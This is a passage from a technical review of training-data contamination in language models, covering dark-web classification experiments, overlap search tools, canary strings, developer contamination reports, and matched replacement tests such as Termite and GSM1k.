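| Task | Naive Bayes, from Choshen and colleagues | Fine-tuned BERT, from Ranaldi and colleagues |
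|---|---|---|
| eBay or legal drugs | 91.4 | 94.4 |
| Legal or illegal drugs | 77.6 | 84.4 |
| Legal or illegal forums | 74.1 | 65.2 |
| Drugs to forums | 78.4 | 50.7 |

Naive Bayes scored 78.4% on forums after training on drug pages, over 20 points higher than any of the networks in the later study. Choshen and colleagues used a single test set of 116 paragraphs, so their figures are less precise and not strictly comparable, but that cannot explain such a large gap. Another word-based method, a support vector machine, scored 85.3% on legal and illegal forums. Both classifiers learned only from their training paragraphs. A model could therefore do well on the forum tasks without earlier exposure to the text, so lack of exposure explains at most part of BERT's failure.

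The forum data may also be unusual. Several neural networks in Choshen and colleagues' study scored far below 50% on it, and one scored 25.9%. A network that had learned nothing would score about 50%, so what these networks learned from the training forums must have been misleading in the test forums.

#### BERT with more labelled examples

Other work shows that BERT can do well on dark-web text without pretraining on it. Jin, Jang and colleagues (2022), in *Shedding New Light on the Language of the Dark Web*, collected 10,000 pages from 7,101 onion services into a dataset called CoDA. Specialists in dark-web crime sorted the pages into ten subjects, such as gambling, hacking and weapons. After fine-tuning on 70% of the pages, BERT achieved an F1 of 92.5 on the rest, compared with 91.2 for a support vector machine using word counts and 87.2 for a network using GloVe vectors. GloVe no longer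 had an advantage over BERT, although BERT's pretraining included no more dark-web text than before.

The team then tested BERT on 2,236 pages from 34 other forums and marketplaces, after removing every training page that came from those sites or mentioned them. BERT still scored 91.9. It could therefore recognise the subjects of pages from sites absent from both its pretraining and its labelled examples.

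CoDA differs from the earlier tasks in ways that could explain this. BERT learned from about 7,000 labelled pages instead of 800 paragraphs, and whole pages give more clues than single lines. The labels are also much clearer. The specialists' agreement on subject had a kappa of 0.88, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They labelled each page separately, whereas DUTA's annotators gave one label to a whole site. Jin and colleagues also report that only 51% of DUTA's texts are unique. Choshen and colleagues removed the duplicate paragraphs, but each remaining paragraph still had its site's label.

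Many paragraphs contain no sign of whether the site is legal. "All times are UTC" counts as illegal because an illegal site displayed it, while a line about accepted credit cards counts as legal. Ranaldi and colleagues asked four people to judge 12 of the drug paragraphs, and their agreement was barely better than chance (kappa = 0.12). Their agreement with the official labels ranged from 0.17 to 0.67. Twelve paragraphs are too few for a reliable estimate, but the examples make the disagreement easy to understand.

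BERT did much better on the same 12 paragraphs after the team trained it further on all the text. Over three runs, it made only two mistakes in 36 judgements. Ranaldi and colleagues call this super-human and ask how BERT could be right about a line like "All times are UTC". They suggest that it had learned some way of identifying the texts, which it could later link to a label.

BERT may have recognised individual sites. If paragraphs from one site were in both the training and the test set, BERT could learn the site's typical wording or layout and give its other paragraphs the same label. A high score would then show little about legal and illegal language. This would also fit BERT's near-chance results when it was trained on drug sites and tested on forums, where the sites were different.

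### Learning the domain or seeing the test

Domain adaptation means continuing a model's pretraining on text from the area where people plan to use it. For BERT, this means further training to predict hidden words, without any labels for the task. Ranaldi and colleagues adapted BERT in two ways, then fine-tuned it on the labelled paragraphs as before. Ordinary adaptation left out the test paragraphs. What they call extreme domain adaptation used the whole collection, including the test set, so BERT was trained on the text of the test paragraphs but never on their labels.

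Ordinary adaptation raised accuracy on legal and illegal forums by almost 6 points and changed the other results by about 1 point or less. Extreme adaptation gave the best BERT scores on all four tasks: 97.4, 89.7, 72.4 and 55.6. Ranaldi and colleagues conclude that BERT achieves its usual high performance only after seeing the test sentences. They infer that huge pretraining corpora may similarly help transformers on ordinary benchmarks, by exposing them to many of the sentences people are likely to write.

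The best evidence for this comes from the legal and illegal drug pages. Extreme adaptation scored 5.9 points higher there than ordinary adaptation, and the reported ranges do not overlap. On the other three tasks, the gains were 1.5 to 3.9 points, and the ranges overlap. For the eBay task, the 2-point gain corresponds to about seven paragraphs.

The cause of the gains is also unclear. Extreme adaptation gave BERT more dark-web text as well as the test paragraphs themselves, so it may have learned more about how drug sites are written or retained something about those particular paragraphs. Researchers could separate these explanations by adapting two copies of BERT to equal amounts of text from the same sites and including the test paragraphs for only one. Members of the group later tried a different approach, comparing an old test of writing database queries with a newly made one.

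Even with the extreme version, BERT scored only 55.6% on forums after training on drug pages, below KERMIT's 58.4% and far below naive Bayes's 78.4%. Seeing the test text in advance did not make up for failing to learn a distinction that applied to both kinds of site.

#### DarkBERT

A larger experiment shows more clearly what a model gains from training on dark web text. In *DarkBERT*, Jin, Jang and colleagues (2023) continued the pretraining of RoBERTa, an improved version of BERT, on English pages from the dark web. They collected about 6.1 million pages, removed duplicates and pages with little content, and replaced sensitive details such as email addresses with placeholders. They trained the model on the remaining 5.2 gigabytes of text for 15 days, then fine-tuned DarkBERT and the original BERT and RoBERTa on the same tasks.

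The table gives F1 scores on text with sensitive details replaced. The BERT column is for the version that ignores capital letters.

| Task | BERT | RoBERTa | DarkBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subjects in DUTA | 78.2 | 78.6 | 80.0 |
| Subjects in CoDA | 92.8 | 93.3 | 94.3 |
| Finding sites that publish stolen data | 70.8 | 44.3 | 84.1 |
| Finding important threads in hacking forums | 26.2 | 18.7 | 54.2 |

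The extra training added only about 1 to 2 points on the two tasks of sorting pages by subject. These tasks have thousands of labelled pages, and subjects such as gambling have obvious vocabulary, so a model can learn most of what these tasks require from surface-web pretraining and the labelled examples.

The gains were much larger where labelled examples were scarce and the task needed specialist knowledge. The dataset for detecting sites that publish stolen files had only 105 positive examples, and the other pages covered similar subjects to make the task harder. In the forum dataset, specialists had marked 249 of 1,873 threads as important, for example because they offered company data or serious malware. DarkBERT's F1 on the forum task was about twice BERT's. With so few positive examples, however, the results may depend heavily on chance variation in fine-tuning. RoBERTa is usually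 stronger than BERT, but it scored 26 points lower on the stolen-files task.

In one example, the team hid the name of a drug that followed the word "Dutch" in the title of a sales page, and had two models predict it. A BERT model trained on Reddit discussions of drugs predicted words such as "singer", "driver" and "sculptor", since "Dutch" often comes before an occupation. DarkBERT predicted "pills" and "oxy". It could have learned what such pages sell from similar pages, without having seen this one.

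DarkBERT's results do not completely separate knowledge of the domain from exposure to the test data, because some CoDA pages may also have been in its pretraining data. The team found pages for both datasets by starting from Ahmia, a search engine for onion sites, and from public lists of addresses. Still, general familiarity with the dark web is enough to explain large gains on specialist tasks, and it could explain much of the smaller gain from extreme adaptation.

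These results all come from small, older models. The standard BERT has about 110 million parameters, and users had to fine-tune it for each task. Current models are far larger, train on trillions of words and can often follow instructions for a new task without labelled examples. They may easily handle the few hundred paragraphs that BERT failed on in 2022, whether or not the text was in their training data.

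### PreCog, a measure of familiarity

The dark-web study treated exposure as all or nothing: a paragraph was either in the pretraining data or not. Ranaldi, Ruzzetti and Zanzotto (2023), in *PreCog*, tried to measure it by degrees. Their method asks BERT to do what it did in pretraining. For a text x of T tokens, they hide one token at a time and check whether the correct one is among BERT's 100 most likely guesses. The score is the share of tokens for which it is:

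PreCog(x) = (1/T) × Σ δᵢ

Here δᵢ is 1 if the list of guesses for position i includes the correct token, and 0 otherwise. If a text has ten tokens and BERT's lists include the correct token at eight positions, the text's PreCog score is 0.8, or 80%. Calculating the score requires only the text and the pretrained model, not the task's labels or the training corpus.

The team tested whether BERT does better on texts with higher PreCog scores. They fine-tuned BERT on eight tasks from the GLUE benchmark and divided all the test items into five bins by PreCog score (0 to 20%, 20 to 40% and so on). Across the bins, the correlation between PreCog and accuracy was 0.97, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. A simpler measure, the share of a text's words that are in BERT's built-in vocabulary, had a correlation of 0.90 with accuracy. Text length had no statistically significant correlation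 with accuracy.

Accuracy on all eight tasks was also higher for items with PreCog scores above 80%. The difference was 8 points for judging whether a sentence is grammatical and 5 points for classifying the sentiment of film reviews, but less than 1 point for RTE, a small test of whether one statement follows from another. The simple vocabulary measure separated RTE items far better, with a difference of 17 points.

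Five bins are very few for comparing correlations. By the usual approximation, the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.97 from five points runs from about 0.65 to almost 1, and the interval for 0.90 runs from about 0.1 to 0.99. The data therefore cannot show that PreCog predicts accuracy better than vocabulary does. Averaging within bins also hides how much individual items vary. In addition, about two-thirds of the items came from a single task, judging whether two questions on Quora mean the same thing.

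Ranaldi and colleagues interpret the correlation as evidence that memorisation is an important part of BERT's success. The main objection is that easy text is predictable whether or not a model has seen it. Most people could fill the gap in "She opened the door and walked into the ___" without having read that sentence before. Allowing 100 guesses makes a correct guess more likely, because common words such as "the" and "of" will be on the list in many positions. Short, conventional sentences may also be easier to classify. Simplicity could therefore raise both PreCog and accuracy, making them correlated even if BERT had memorised nothing.

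BERT trained on books and Wikipedia, not on Quora, yet about a third of the Quora question pairs had PreCog scores above 80%. These scores are more likely to come from familiar words and phrasing than from BERT having read the questions. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing models that had trained on a text with models that had not.

PreCog has no such comparison. To show that PreCog detects exposure, researchers would need to compare its scores on texts from BERT's corpus with its scores on equally simple texts from outside that corpus. Ranaldi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not check how much of the GLUE tasks BERT's pretraining data covered.

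## Checking that a text is absent

Ranaldi and colleagues inferred from the source of their dark-web paragraphs that the text was absent from the pretraining data. Searching the training corpus is the direct check, and outsiders can do this when the developer publishes it. Such searches look for shared wording, so their results depend on how much text must overlap to count as a match.

### Measuring overlap

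A researcher usually begins by normalising the test item and the corpus: putting everything in lower case, removing punctuation and reducing repeated spaces to one. This keeps trivial differences from hiding a match. The next step is to cut the item into n-grams, which are overlapping runs of n consecutive words. An item of L words has L − n + 1 of them. The researcher looks up each run in the corpus and calculates the share that occur there:

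overlap = (number of runs found at least once in the corpus) / (L − n + 1)

A 40-word question contains 28 runs of 13 words. The first run covers words 1 to 13, the second covers words 2 to 14, and the last covers words 28 to 40. If 7 of these runs occur in the corpus, the overlap is 7/28, or 25%, so the question fails a limit of 20% but passes a limit of 80%. Seven consecutive runs span only 19 words, so the match could be a single quoted sentence in an otherwise new question.

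Small edits can reduce the overlap sharply, because a single word can belong to as many as 13 runs. If someone posts the whole question online but changes the 14th and 27th words, only the first and last runs still match, and the overlap falls from 100% to 7%. Shorter runs are less sensitive to edits, but they match unrelated text more often.

The convention of checking for 13-word matches goes back to GPT-3, which OpenAI described in 2020. OpenAI flagged a test item if any run of 13 words in it also occurred in the training data. Later developers instead set limits on the share of matching text, such as the 20% and 80% that Meta used for Llama 2 in 2023.

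### Searching trillions of words

Reading all of a large corpus for every search would take far too long, so search tools build an index first. Infini-gram (2024) uses a suffix array. A suffix is the text from some position to the end, so "banana" has six: banana, anana, nana, ana, na and a. The array lists the starting positions of all suffixes in alphabetical order. Every occurrence of "ana" begins a suffix, and the alphabetical order puts these suffixes next to each other. To find them, the tool compares "ana" with the suffix in the middle of the list, keeps the half where the matches must begin, and repeats. Doubling the corpus adds one step, and a list of ten trillion positions needs about 43.

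The drawback of infini-gram is that its index takes up six times as much storage as the text, according to Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) in *INFINI-GRAM MINI*. Their tool, infini-gram mini, uses the FM-index, a structure that biologists use to search DNA. The FM-index relies on the character just before each suffix.

| Suffixes of "banana" in order | Character before |
|---|---|
| (end of text) | a |
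| a | n |
| ana | n |
| anana | b |
| banana | (none) |
| na | a |
| nana | a |

To count "ana", the tool works backwards from the last letter. Three suffixes start with "a". Two of them follow an "n", so "na" occurs twice. Both suffixes that start with "na" follow an "a", so "ana" also occurs twice. The number of steps depends on the length of the search string, not the size of the corpus.

The right-hand column contains all the letters of the original text in a different order. Identical letters tend to end up together, which makes the column easy to compress. The tool can rebuild the text from this column, so infini-gram mini does not need a separate copy, and its index is 44% of the text's size. Xu and colleagues indexed 46 terabytes, or several trillion words, in 50 days on one machine. Counting how often a 50-character string occurs takes less than two seconds in any of their corpora.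 Retrieving 3,000 characters of the surrounding document takes up to 4.5 seconds, compared with milliseconds for infini-gram.

### Overlap in 24 benchmarks

Xu and colleagues used the tool to look for 24 benchmarks in three sources: the Pile, a corpus with text up to 2020; DCLM-baseline, a filtered selection of web pages up to 2022; and Common Crawl snapshots from early 2025. They sampled at most 1,000 items per benchmark. For each item, they took the question, or the passage in reading tests, and searched for the 50-character strings starting at each word. They called an item clean if less than 20% of its strings occurred in the corpus, dirty if at least 80% did, and suspicious otherwise.

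The table gives the percentage of dirty items in some of these benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Pile | DCLM-baseline | January 2025 crawl | February 2025 crawl |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (reading) | 2.8 | 40.1 | 2.7 | 33.0 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 1.4 | 32.6 | 11.9 | 4.0 |
| MMLU (academic subjects) | 13.2 | 27.7 | 13.5 | 9.0 |
| OpenbookQA (elementary science) | 10.8 | 15.6 | 14.6 | 30.2 |
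| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.0 | 0.2 | 5.5 | 0.8 |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 10.0 | 3.3 |
| GPQA (graduate science) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.9 | 2.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Benchmarks that were clean in the older corpora, such as GPQA, had started to appear on the web by 2025. Contamination rates also vary greatly between snapshots. The rate for SQuAD rose from 2.7% to 33.0% in a month, so searching one snapshot is a poor way to check whether a model trained on many has seen a text.

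The choice of limit matters as much as the choice of corpus. HellaSwag has no dirty items in DCLM-baseline, but 341 of its 1,000 sampled items are suspicious. Rejecting every item above 20% would discard those 341, while an 80% limit would keep the whole sample.

A low rate also does not show that a benchmark is uncontaminated. Only one of the 500 problem descriptions in SWE-bench Verified was dirty in each 2025 snapshot, yet OpenAI found that models from three companies could reproduce some of the fixes. The search was for the descriptions, mostly in web pages, but the fixes come from public code repositories that many model developers use for training.

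### Matches that give no answer away

A dirty item's answer may not have leaked. Xu and colleagues used a language model to sort the dirty items into four groups based on the text around each match.

| What the corpus contains | Pile | DCLM-baseline | January 2025 crawl |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question and answer, as in the test | 72.5% | 82.6% | 58.0% |
| Question, with the answer in other words | 4.5% | 2.1% | 6.2% |
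| Question without the answer | 18.1% | 10.9% | 30.2% |
| Unrelated text | 3.1% | 1.0% | 3.0% |

Unrelated matches came from very short questions. For example, "Where do you buy vegetables?" appears in both a commonsense test and a page of disconnected dialogue. Most of the GSM8K matches without an answer came from a dataset that pairs questions with deliberately wrong solutions to test whether models can spot the errors. A model that memorised these pages would have learned the wrong answers.

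The language model was given only about 850 characters of each page. It would have missed an answer key further down, so the real share of pages with answers may be higher.

Reading tests produce another kind of misleading match. Their passages often come from public sources such as Wikipedia, so a corpus can contain the passage without the question. OpenAI's check on GPT-3 flagged more than 90% of the items in three reading tests. In every match the researchers inspected, the training data contained the passage but not the question and answer. Exposure to the passage may still help a little, but the model receives the passage during the test anyway. The 40% figure for SQuAD in DCLM-baseline is therefore less worrying than a similar figure would be for MMLU, where the question itself matched.

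### Leaks that a search misses

A search can also miss leaks, and this error is harder to measure because nobody knows how many were missed. Infini-gram mini does not normalise text, so even a different capital letter breaks a match. Rewording also defeats searches that do normalise text. In *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (2023), Yang, Chiang and colleagues fine-tuned a 13-billion-parameter model on reworded test items that n-gram checks did not catch. The model scored about as well as GPT-4 on the original tests.

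Reworded items also get into real training data. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), a document published with the model, describes an odd answer to a 2025 competition problem. The problem asked for the sum of a fraction's numerator and denominator. The model's written working ended with 27,903/32,768, which would give 60,671, but the model gave the correct answer, 237. Anthropic suspected memorisation and found reworded questions, official solutions and answers written by other models in the training corpus, despite its efforts to remove them.

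The transcript alone is weaker evidence of a leak than it looks. One line earlier, the model had 27,904 instead of 27,903, and 27,904/32,768 simplifies to 109/128, whose numerator and denominator add up to 237. The model may have corrected its mistake without writing down the correction. The material in the corpus is better evidence, though it does not show how much the leak raised the score.

#### Translated test items

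Translating a test item removes almost all matching wording but preserves the answer. In *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation*, Abbas, Shammaa and Awad (2026) fine-tuned four small open models on English training questions, then repeated the fine-tuning with Arabic translations of 10%, 50% or 100% of the test items added to the training data. They tested all versions on the original English test questions. They also measured how often each model gave the same answer to a question in English, Arabic and French.

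| Model | English MMLU, no test items | English MMLU, all test items in Arabic | Same answer in three languages, no test items | Same answer, all test items in Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 57.7% | 69.0% | 23.9% | 30.5% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 33.2% | 43.1% | 17.6% | 34.5% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 55.3% | 58.1% | 9.0% | 49.0% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 22.0% | 28.4% | 27.4% | 85.1% |

All four English scores rose, but an English n-gram search of the added text would have found almost nothing. Two methods that examine the model instead of the corpus also did badly. One shuffles the answer options, hides a wrong one and checks whether the model gives the letter that option had in the original test. Only Llama clearly did this after training on half or more of the items. The other uses the probabilities of individual tokens and never did better than chance on MMLU.

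Leaked answers may not have caused the whole rise. Abbas and colleagues acknowledge that models that received more Arabic test items also received more training in total. A fairer comparison would train models on the same number of Arabic questions from outside the test. Gemma's scores are close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so its gain is weak evidence of recall. Results were mixed on a reading test that included the passage in the prompt, and Mistral's score fell by more than half.

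Abbas and colleagues propose agreement between languages as a warning sign, but agreement did not rise in line with scores. Mistral's score improved most, yet its agreement barely changed. Gemma's agreement reached 85% while its accuracy stayed below 30%, so most of the answers that matched across languages must have been wrong.

### When the corpus is secret

Outsiders cannot search the training data of most leading models, so they have to rely on what developers report. *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (2024) argues that anyone who publishes results on a public test should also release the training data or publish overlap statistics. It compares these statistics to the confidence intervals that statisticians report with their estimates.

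According to its card for Opus 4.5, Anthropic removed documents with at least five exact question-and-answer pairs from a test when the questions were short. For longer items, it cut documents and tests into runs of 20 tokens and removed any document with an overlap above 40%. It also removed documents containing canary strings, markers that benchmark authors add for this purpose. Staff then searched the remaining data for fragments of the tests.

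These rules miss some test material. For example, a blog post that quotes one or two multiple-choice questions passes the first filter. The card reports "low levels of contamination" for many tests but gives no overlap figures, so readers cannot judge how well the filters worked.

Anthropic's later cards are uneven. In the one for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026), the company refers back to the same methods, reports a score of 99.79% on the 2025 competition problems, and warns that contamination may have inflated that score.

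According to the card for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026), Anthropic found that the training corpus contained most of the question-and-answer pairs from CharXiv, a test about scientific charts. Anthropic still reported the CharXiv score because the model did no worse on 100 rewritten items. It also found many images from MMMU-Pro, a test based on university exams and textbooks, and left that score out because it could not write enough equally hard variants.

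For SWE-bench, a Claude model compared each proposed fix with the reference and estimated the probability that it was memorised. Removing suspect problems, which made up 8% to 15% of each version of the test at the main setting, reduced Mythos Preview's lead over Opus 4.6 by at most 3.5 points. This check relies on another Anthropic model's judgement, but the lead remained when Anthropic varied the probability cutoff.

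BrowseComp questions require facts that are hard to find on the web, and Anthropic suspected that some of the answers had leaked into the corpus. Without web access or time to reason, Mythos Preview answered 24.0% correctly, but some of its responses were long and contained deduction. Among the short ones, 15.1% were correct, which Anthropic considers a better upper limit on memorisation of the test. Some of those answers could still have come from the original sources of the facts rather than from leaked test answers.

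The table of contents of Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) lists no section on contamination. The card does list the websites blocked during two tests that involve web search. Blocking these sites stops a model from looking up the answers there during the test, but does not affect what it learned in training.

### Canary strings

A canary string is a long, unique sequence of characters that benchmark authors put in their files. Developers can then remove every document that contains it without recognising the questions. BIG-bench, a large collection of language tasks, introduced the practice in 2022, and many later benchmarks include the same string.

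A canary string keeps a test out of training data only if people keep the string when they copy the test and developers filter for it. *reasons to care about canary strings*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that GPT-4, Claude Opus 3, Claude Sonnet 3.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 could all reproduce the BIG-bench string. According to the post, Google confirmed that it does not filter by canary string and uses other methods to remove benchmarks. A commenter with direct knowledge of Gemini says that Google looks for the benchmark questions themselves, and considers this the stronger approach.

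Searching for the questions finds copies that have lost the string, while searching for the string finds reworded questions and worked solutions if their authors included it. The commenter would prefer to use both filters.

The result for Opus 4.5 is harder to explain, because Anthropic says it filtered on the BIG-bench string. Some documents may have contained the string in an altered form, but nobody outside the company can check.

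A model is extremely unlikely to guess a canary string, so reproducing one is strong evidence that the string was somewhere in the training data. It does not show that the test was there too, because blog posts and forum threads about evaluation also print the string, often without any test items. Failure to reproduce the string proves even less, since the model may have seen it too few times to memorise it, or someone may have removed it before reposting the test.

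After its study of SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI recommended strict filtering by canary string. It also advised benchmark authors to protect their files with a password, which keeps out ordinary crawlers even if developers ignore the string.

### Absent documents, sentences and facts

Absence is easiest to show for a whole document. If several long, distinctive passages from it do not occur in the full training data, the model almost certainly did not train on that document or a close copy. Parts of it may still appear elsewhere in the training data, like the line "All times are UTC" in the dark-web study.

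To show that a sentence is absent, a researcher has to search for it separately and decide how much a passage can differ from it and still count as a match. A corpus can lack the exact sentence but contain a translation of it. Researchers make the same decision when they filter non-members for OLMo-Detect or keep test items out of the training data for Hubble's clean models.

Searching a corpus for specific wording cannot show that a fact is absent, because a fact can be stated in too many ways. For example, OpenbookQA includes a question about whether a red-tailed hawk is most likely to swoop down on an eagle, a cow, a gecko or a deer. Removing every copy of the question from a corpus would leave many pages about hawks hunting small animals. Learning from those pages is legitimate if the test is meant to measure knowledge, but if it is meant to measure reasoning, a model trained on the conclusion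 can answer without reasoning. A fact is certain to be absent only if it arose after the developers collected their last training data, as with the result of a later election.

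## Comparing an old test with a matched new one

Researchers can estimate how much a leaked test raised a model's score by writing a new test to the same specification, giving the model both and comparing the scores. A search of the training corpus can show that the test leaked, but not the size of this effect.

Researchers first describe the old test in enough detail to imitate it, including the kind of question, the number of steps in a solution, the wording and the scoring. They then write new items to that description and keep them off the public web. They check that the two sets are equally hard, then run the same models on both with the same instructions.

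*Excess Separability* requires the two sets to match so closely that someone who sees only an item's text can do no better than chance at guessing which set it came from. Randomly splitting one pool of items meets this standard exactly, but only someone who controls the model's training can then include one half in the training data and withhold the other. A set written later can only come close to the standard, and most benchmarks have no such matched set.

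Rewording old items takes less work than writing new ones, but a paraphrase usually keeps the original answer. ConStat, a 2024 method, compares scores on an old test with scores on paraphrases or on new items of the same kind. *SPENCE* (Safarzadeh, Patel and colleagues, 2026) reports that ConStat's developers often found larger effects with the new items.

### The gap and its standard error

If a model answers a share a₁ of n₁ old items correctly and a share a₂ of n₂ new ones, the estimated inflation is

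gap = a₁ − a₂.

Chance affects this figure, because a different selection of equally hard items would have given slightly different scores. The standard error measures how much:

SE = √[a₁(1 − a₁)/n₁ + a₂(1 − a₂)/n₂].

If the sets are equally hard and the old score is not inflated, the gap will be within about two standard errors of zero 95% of the time.

Suppose a model answers 80% of 1,000 old items and 74% of 500 new ones correctly. The 6-point gap has a standard error of 2.3 points, so it is 2.6 standard errors from zero and chance is an unlikely explanation. With only 100 new items, the standard error would be 4.6 points and the same gap would be weak evidence of a real difference. At accuracies near 80%, a 3-point gap reaches two standard errors only when each set has about 1,400 items.

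This formula assumes that the items are independent. Often they are not, because several questions may concern the same passage or database, and a model that misunderstands it will get many of them wrong. A more cautious method is to average the scores within each group and treat the group as the unit:

SE = √(s₁²/k₁ + s₂²/k₂),

where s is the standard deviation of the group averages and k is the number of groups. Neither formula allows for a difference in difficulty. If the new items are harder, adding more of them only makes the wrong estimate more precise.

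### Termite and Spider

Some of the researchers behind the dark-web study used a matched test to examine OpenAI's GPT-3.5 in *Investigating the Impact of Data Contamination of Large Language Models* (Ranaldi, Ruzzetti and colleagues, 2024). They chose text-to-SQL, a task in which a model turns a question into a query in SQL, a language for retrieving data from databases. A database consists of tables with named columns. If asked for the number of continents, for example, the model has to write a query that counts the rows in the continents table.

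The old test, the validation set of the 2018 public benchmark Spider, has 1,035 questions about 20 databases. The team wrote a new test, Termite, with 202 questions about 10 databases. The databases are close in size, averaging 4.2 tables in Spider and 4.0 in Termite, with about 5.5 columns per table in both. Termite also uses Spider's four difficulty levels, which depend on the operations in the correct query. Easy queries use one table, while harder ones combine several tables or place one query inside another.

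The team built the databases by hand because a new test assembled from public sources such as Wikipedia may contain material models have already seen. They then encrypted the files and distributed the password with them, so that researchers could read the test but a crawler that downloaded it would store only unreadable data. Encryption does not stop a developer from opening the files on purpose or a user from reposting the questions.

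To compare difficulty, ten people who knew SQL looked at 20 random questions from each test and tried to choose the correct query from three options. Their average accuracy was 91% on Spider and 94% on Termite. These scores suggest that the tests are similarly difficult, but choosing a query is easier than writing one, and scores so close to 100% make a difference in difficulty hard to detect.

#### Recall and accuracy

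The team first tested whether GPT-3.5 knew the Spider databases. They hid a quarter of the column names in each table, removed the sample data and asked the model to supply the missing names. It recovered an average of 33.4% of the hidden names in Spider and 13.2% in Termite, a difference of about 2.1 standard errors. A model can guess some names from the rest of the table, so the Termite figure is a rough baseline for guessing. That baseline may be too low, because most of the Termite databases have Italian names, such as *farmacia* (pharmacy) and *voli* (flights), and any Italian in the column names would make them harder to guess.

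Next, GPT-3.5 wrote queries for both tests. The scoring software ran each query and its reference query on up to 1,000 randomly filled databases, and counted the model's query as correct if the two always returned the same results. The table gives average accuracy in percent, with the standard deviation across databases.

| Level | Spider | Termite | Gap | Standard error | Gap in standard errors |
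|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90.1 ± 11.7 | 74.0 ± 21.2 | 16.1 | 7.2 | 2.2 |
| Medium | 77.2 ± 16.4 | 67.1 ± 24.8 | 10.1 | 8.7 | 1.2 |
| Hard | 48.8 ± 23.2 | 28.3 ± 23.8 | 20.5 | 9.1 | 2.2 |
| Extra-hard | 30.9 ± 23.8 | 31.1 ± 24.5 | −0.2 | 9.4 | 0.0 |

For easy queries, the standard error is √(11.65²/20 + 21.19²/10) = 7.2 points. The easy and hard gaps are each a little over two standard errors. With so few databases, the usual 95% threshold is slightly above two, so both gaps only just pass it. Testing four levels also makes it more likely that one or two will pass by chance.

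Ranaldi and colleagues conclude that contamination led to overestimates of GPT-3.5's ability. The results are consistent with that, but the published scores for individual databases give reason to doubt it. If knowing a database raised accuracy, GPT-3.5 should have done best on the Spider databases whose columns it could recall. It recovered none of the hidden column names in six databases and at least 40% of them in nine others. On easy queries, its average accuracy was 89% in the first group and 93% in the second. The corresponding figures were 80% and 79% on medium queries, and 51% and 52% on hard ones. Recall of column names therefore did not predict accuracy on medium or hard queries, although GPT-3.5 could have memorised queries without memorising the columns.

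#### Removing the links between tables

The team also looked for a sign of memorisation that did not depend on the two tests being equally hard. They removed the foreign keys and the sample data from the descriptions of both sets of databases. A foreign key links a column in one table to a column in another, for example each car's maker number to a row in a table of makers. A model needs these links to combine tables correctly. If a model remembers the original structure, removing this information should harm its performance less, so the team predicted a smaller drop in performance on Spider than on Termite.

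| Level | Change on Spider, in points | Change on Termite, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | +1.0 | −12.0 |
| Medium | −4.5 | −3.4 |
| Hard | −0.1 | −5.7 |
| Extra-hard | −2.0 | −2.2 |

Easy and hard queries fit the prediction, but medium ones do not, since their loss was slightly larger on Spider. The results for extra-hard queries are almost equal.

The result for easy queries is also less convincing than it looks. Easy queries use only one table, so removing links between tables should barely affect them. Losing the sample data may have mattered more, or the drop may be partly chance. Termite has about 50 easy queries, so a 12-point drop is about six queries, spread over four databases. The average for hard queries hides even larger swings, with accuracy falling from 67% to 0% on one Termite database and rising from 0% to 50% on another.

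### GSM1k

A larger matched test covers school mathematics. GSM8K, released by OpenAI in 2021, contains word problems that need only basic arithmetic, with 1,319 in its test set. By April 2024, the best models' reported scores were above 95%. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) tested whether such scores would carry over to new problems. They followed the example of Recht and colleagues, who built new versions of two image benchmarks in 2019.

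Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, hired people to write a new test, GSM1k, without help from language models. Each writer saw three GSM8K problems and wrote a new one with a set number of steps. In one problem, a street performer breaks three guitar strings a week at $3 each, and the solver must work out the yearly cost. Other workers then solved the problems without seeing the intended answers, and the team discarded any problem on which the answers disagreed. Of 2,108 problems, 1,375 passed all the checks. Models make more mistakes with large numbers, so the team removed more problems to make the answers similar in size to GSM8K's, which left 1,205. The team paid the workers about $180,000.

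To see whether people could tell the tests apart, the team showed them four GSM8K problems and one GSM1k problem and asked them to pick the odd one out. They were right in 21.8% of 1,205 attempts, 1.6 standard errors above the 20% expected by chance. In a test of difficulty, 14 people solved an average of 4.1 GSM8K problems in 15 minutes, and 4.4 from GSM1k. This suggests that GSM1k is no harder, but the standard error of the difference is about 0.4 problems, so GSM1k could be moderately harder or easier.

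#### Gaps by model family

Zhang and colleagues ran 63 models on both tests. The standard prompt included five solved examples from GSM8K's training set, and an alternative prompt used examples from elsewhere. The table averages the published gaps within each model family. A positive gap means a higher score on GSM8K.

| Family | Models | Gap in points, standard prompt | Gap in points, alternative prompt |
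|---|---|---|---|
| Yi | 2 | 5.8 | 4.0 |
| Xwin-Math | 3 | 5.3 | 2.7 |
| Phi | 6 | 3.8 | 2.3 |
| Llama 3 | 4 | 3.5 | 0.3 |
| Mistral and Mixtral | 10 | 2.3 | 0.9 |
| Llama 2 | 3 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| GPT | 4 | 0.1 | −1.2 |
| Gemini | 4 | −0.7 | 0.9 |
| Claude | 4 | −0.8 | −0.8 |

Yi-6B-Chat had the largest gap with the standard prompt, at 8.0 points. Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B, a Mistral model trained further on mathematics, scored 82.6% on GSM8K and 75.4% on GSM1k, a gap of 7.2 points, or more than four standard errors. Its gap was almost the same with the alternative prompt.

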